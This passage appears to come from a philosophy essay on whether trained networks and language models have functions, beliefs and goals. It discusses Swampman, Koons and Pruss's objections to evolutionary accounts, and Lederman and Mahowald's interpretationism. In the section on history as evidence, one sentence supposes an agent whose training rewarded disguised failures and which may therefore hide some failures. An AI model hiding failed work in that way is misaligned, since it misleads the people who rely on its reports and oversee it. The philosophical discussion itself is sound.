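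The student's habit of tripling its input can inherit a function, as the supervised copy of the lever-pulling robot may have done. Its weights have only the functions that its own training gave them, which is to help match the teacher. These two standards conflict when the teacher makes mistakes. If the teacher's weight had slipped to 2.9 before distillation, the student would learn to answer 5.8 when the input is 2. Its weights would be doing what training selected them for, but the answer should be 6. Similarly, a student of the agent that learned to deliver parcels might plan the same routes, but training would have preserved its Texas feature for agreeing with the teacher, not for getting parcels to Dallas. If engineers then tested many students on real deliveries and kept the best, the survivors would begin to have functions that depended on Texas itself.

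Chance could also produce the same weights as training. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, the odds against this are a number with about 4.8 billion digits, but for a tiny network they are much smaller. If a computer picks a single weight at random from 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 9.9, it has a one in a hundred chance of picking 3.0. That weight triples numbers as well as a trained one, but it has no normal function if nobody ever tests it.

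Suppose engineers generate thousands of random weights, test them and keep the ones that give correct answers. Each surviving weight is there because of what it does, so it has at least the beginnings of a function, even though training never adjusted it. Something can therefore have functions even if it arose by chance, as mutations do. Swampman lacks functions when he first appears because nothing in him has yet been kept because of what it does.

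### Minds that depend on distant events

Koons and Pruss, who also criticized theories that base all functions on intentions, have a different objection to evolutionary theories of function. They imagine a planet like Earth where a strange law of nature carries every organism, just before it dies, to an endless region called the Great Grazing Ground and leaves a fake corpse behind. Nothing that happens in this region can ever affect the planet. In one version, the organisms die on arrival, while in the other, immortal aliens rescue them and make them fertile again, and they and their descendants live and breed forever.

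The planet itself is physically the same in both versions. In the first, natural selection has taken place, so the planet's people have functions and can have minds. In the second, no organism ever dies or stops reproducing. Koons and Pruss conclude that this version has no selection, so on an evolutionary account the people have no functions and no minds. Whether these people have minds would therefore depend on the aliens, who cannot affect them in any way. Koons and Pruss call such dependence "spooky" and "acausal".

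The best reply is that selection on the planet depends on which organisms leave offspring there. Suppose a farmer gives every cow that kicks to a sanctuary, where the cows live long lives and have many calves. Her herd still becomes calm, because kicking cows leave fewer calves in it. Similarly, animals with stronger hearts would stay on the planet longer and leave more offspring there, whatever the aliens did. In both versions, the planet's animals have strong hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped well.

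On this reply, having a mind no longer depends on distant events, but it still depends on whether a creature's ancestors had rivals. Two lines of animals could have ancestors that lived in exactly the same way, except that one line had competitors with weaker hearts and the other never had any competitors. Only the first line went through selection, and it would be odd if only its descendants could have beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a partial remedy, on which a trait that has already gained a function keeps it while there is no variation, as long as the trait is still useful. Shea's account goes further because it does not always require rivals. A selected-effects theorist who accepts this gives up relying on selection alone, but the theory no longer makes minds depend on what happened to competitors.

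Koons and Pruss also argue that evolutionary accounts make the mind appear a generation later than the brain structures responsible for it. They imagine Sim, the first animal with the structures responsible for consciousness. On these accounts, the structures gained a function only by helping Sim reproduce, so Sim's children were conscious and Sim was not, although they all behaved alike. A similar argument applies to beliefs. A defender can reply that functions emerge gradually over many generations, so no child suddenly has a mind that its parent lacked. But it still follows that having beliefs did not change how the first creatures with beliefs behaved.

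Koons and Pruss prefer Aristotle's view that things have powers directed towards certain ends as part of their nature. On this view, a mind doesn't need a particular history, but we have no obvious way to find out whether a trained network has such a nature.

### The case for judging by behaviour

Interpretationism also implies that a mind doesn't need a particular history. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) trace the view to Daniel Dennett and Davidson. They define it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use.

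Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground doesn't help us predict its fall, because we can tell when it wants this only by watching it fall. If we say that a woman wants coffee, we can predict that she will buy some, stop after several cups, and perhaps want more tomorrow. Atomic physics would in principle be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict when she will visit a café.

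People can be wrong about which explanations are good. Someone might talk to ELIZA, an early chatbot, for an hour and decide that it had beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald answer that we would predict its mistakes better by treating it as a lookup table.

They think interpretationists can make a stronger case that language models have beliefs. If you tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask it to describe Lu, it may say that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. This answer comes from the model's weights, but in practice nobody could predict it from them. It is much easier to predict the answer by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history. Attributing a false belief can also help with prediction. If the model makes up that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can expect it to put Lu's office in Cambridge. If the model contradicted itself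 whenever anyone asked it a further question, about Lu or anything else, interpretationists would conclude that it had no beliefs.

On this view, a language model could have beliefs and desires now, whatever its training rewarded and whether or not it is conscious. Swampman would have them as soon as he stepped out of the swamp, and a network produced by chance would have the same attitudes as a trained network that behaved the same way. The view also explains how ancient people could be right about one another's beliefs while badly wrong about the brain. Dennett's coin detector supports it too, since he used the example to argue that no hidden fact settles what a state means once we have the best interpretation.

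Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. Grindrod's idea that a model's words get their meaning from earlier uses does not explain how, because nobody had used the name for Robespierre before. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone, so they take such cases as some evidence that models have intentions.

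The intention might instead belong to the user who asked for the name. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a program generating random prompts could produce the same request, and the model's new name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.

Teleosemantics offers another explanation. If training gave the model the function of using names to pick out whoever the surrounding text describes, the new name would have the derived function of picking out Robespierre, just as a new bee dance can direct bees to a new patch of flowers. The example is therefore a reason to doubt that models can only pass on old meanings, but it does not favour interpretationism over teleosemantics.

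### Having a goal and seeming to have one

Critics of interpretationism complain that it cannot distinguish a system that has goals from one that is merely useful to describe as having them. Part of the problem is that some observers find an explanation easier to use than others do. A being that could calculate the effects of a billion weights as easily as we add two numbers would not need to suppose that the model had beliefs about Lu. It would be strange if the model therefore had beliefs for us but not for this being. An interpretationist can answer that the model's statements about Lu fit together in the same way whether or not anyone notices. This makes beliefs less dependent on observers, but only by basing them on a pattern in the behaviour rather than on the explanation's usefulness.

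Interpretationism has more trouble with a case that Koons and Pruss use against simpler forms of functionalism. People with locked-in syndrome can barely move, so they produce very little behaviour to explain, but they still have beliefs. Interpretationists will probably appeal to what these people would do if they could move. But suppose a device in someone's brain would force her to follow a certain script if she were about to depart from it, but she happens to follow it unaided. The device has changed what she would do in other circumstances, but since it has never acted, it cannot have taken away her beliefs. We want to set the device aside and ask how her brain normally works, but interpretationism does not tell us what "normally" means.

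### History as evidence

A middle position is that a history of selection is evidence that a system has beliefs and goals, and helps to determine what they are about, but is not necessary for having them. Papineau illustrates how history can be evidence with an old bicycle used as a spinning wheel. If you knew everything about how it works, you would learn nothing more from its past about what it can do. But if you knew only that it could spin cotton, learning that it used to be a bicycle would help explain why it does this awkwardly. Likewise, if an agent has repaired every program so far, but we know from records that its training also rewarded disguised failures, we have reason to expect it to disguise some failures later.

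History also seems to help determine the content of some mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that everyone can agree that Swampman does not remember Davidson's life. His thoughts about "my wife" are not clearly about Davidson's wife, because he has never had contact with her. His belief that the ground is wet does not seem to depend on history in this way. By the same reasoning, a language model made by chance might represent that 7 is greater than 5, but its "Texas" feature would not be about Texas until something connected it with the place. A copy of a trained model would have that connection from the start.

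This fits most people's judgements about Swampman better than either extreme, but it leaves a problem. If no history is necessary, something in the present has to supply the content of his beliefs, even a belief about wet ground. Success semantics could supply it if we already knew what Swampman desired. One proposal is that a desire is for whatever makes it go away, so his thirst is a desire for water because drinking ends it. But a blow to the head would end it too, and nobody thinks thirst is a desire for that. Selection gives a simple reason to exclude the blow, since thirst spread among animals by getting them to drink.

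Without that history, we need another way to distinguish satisfying a desire from merely stopping it. Self-maintenance might provide one for Swampman, because water and a blow to the head could both end his thirst, but only water helps keep his body going. It would not help with a network made by chance, which does nothing to maintain itself. The network would have to acquire its standard of success in the way Shea describes, by being used, corrected and kept because it had succeeded.
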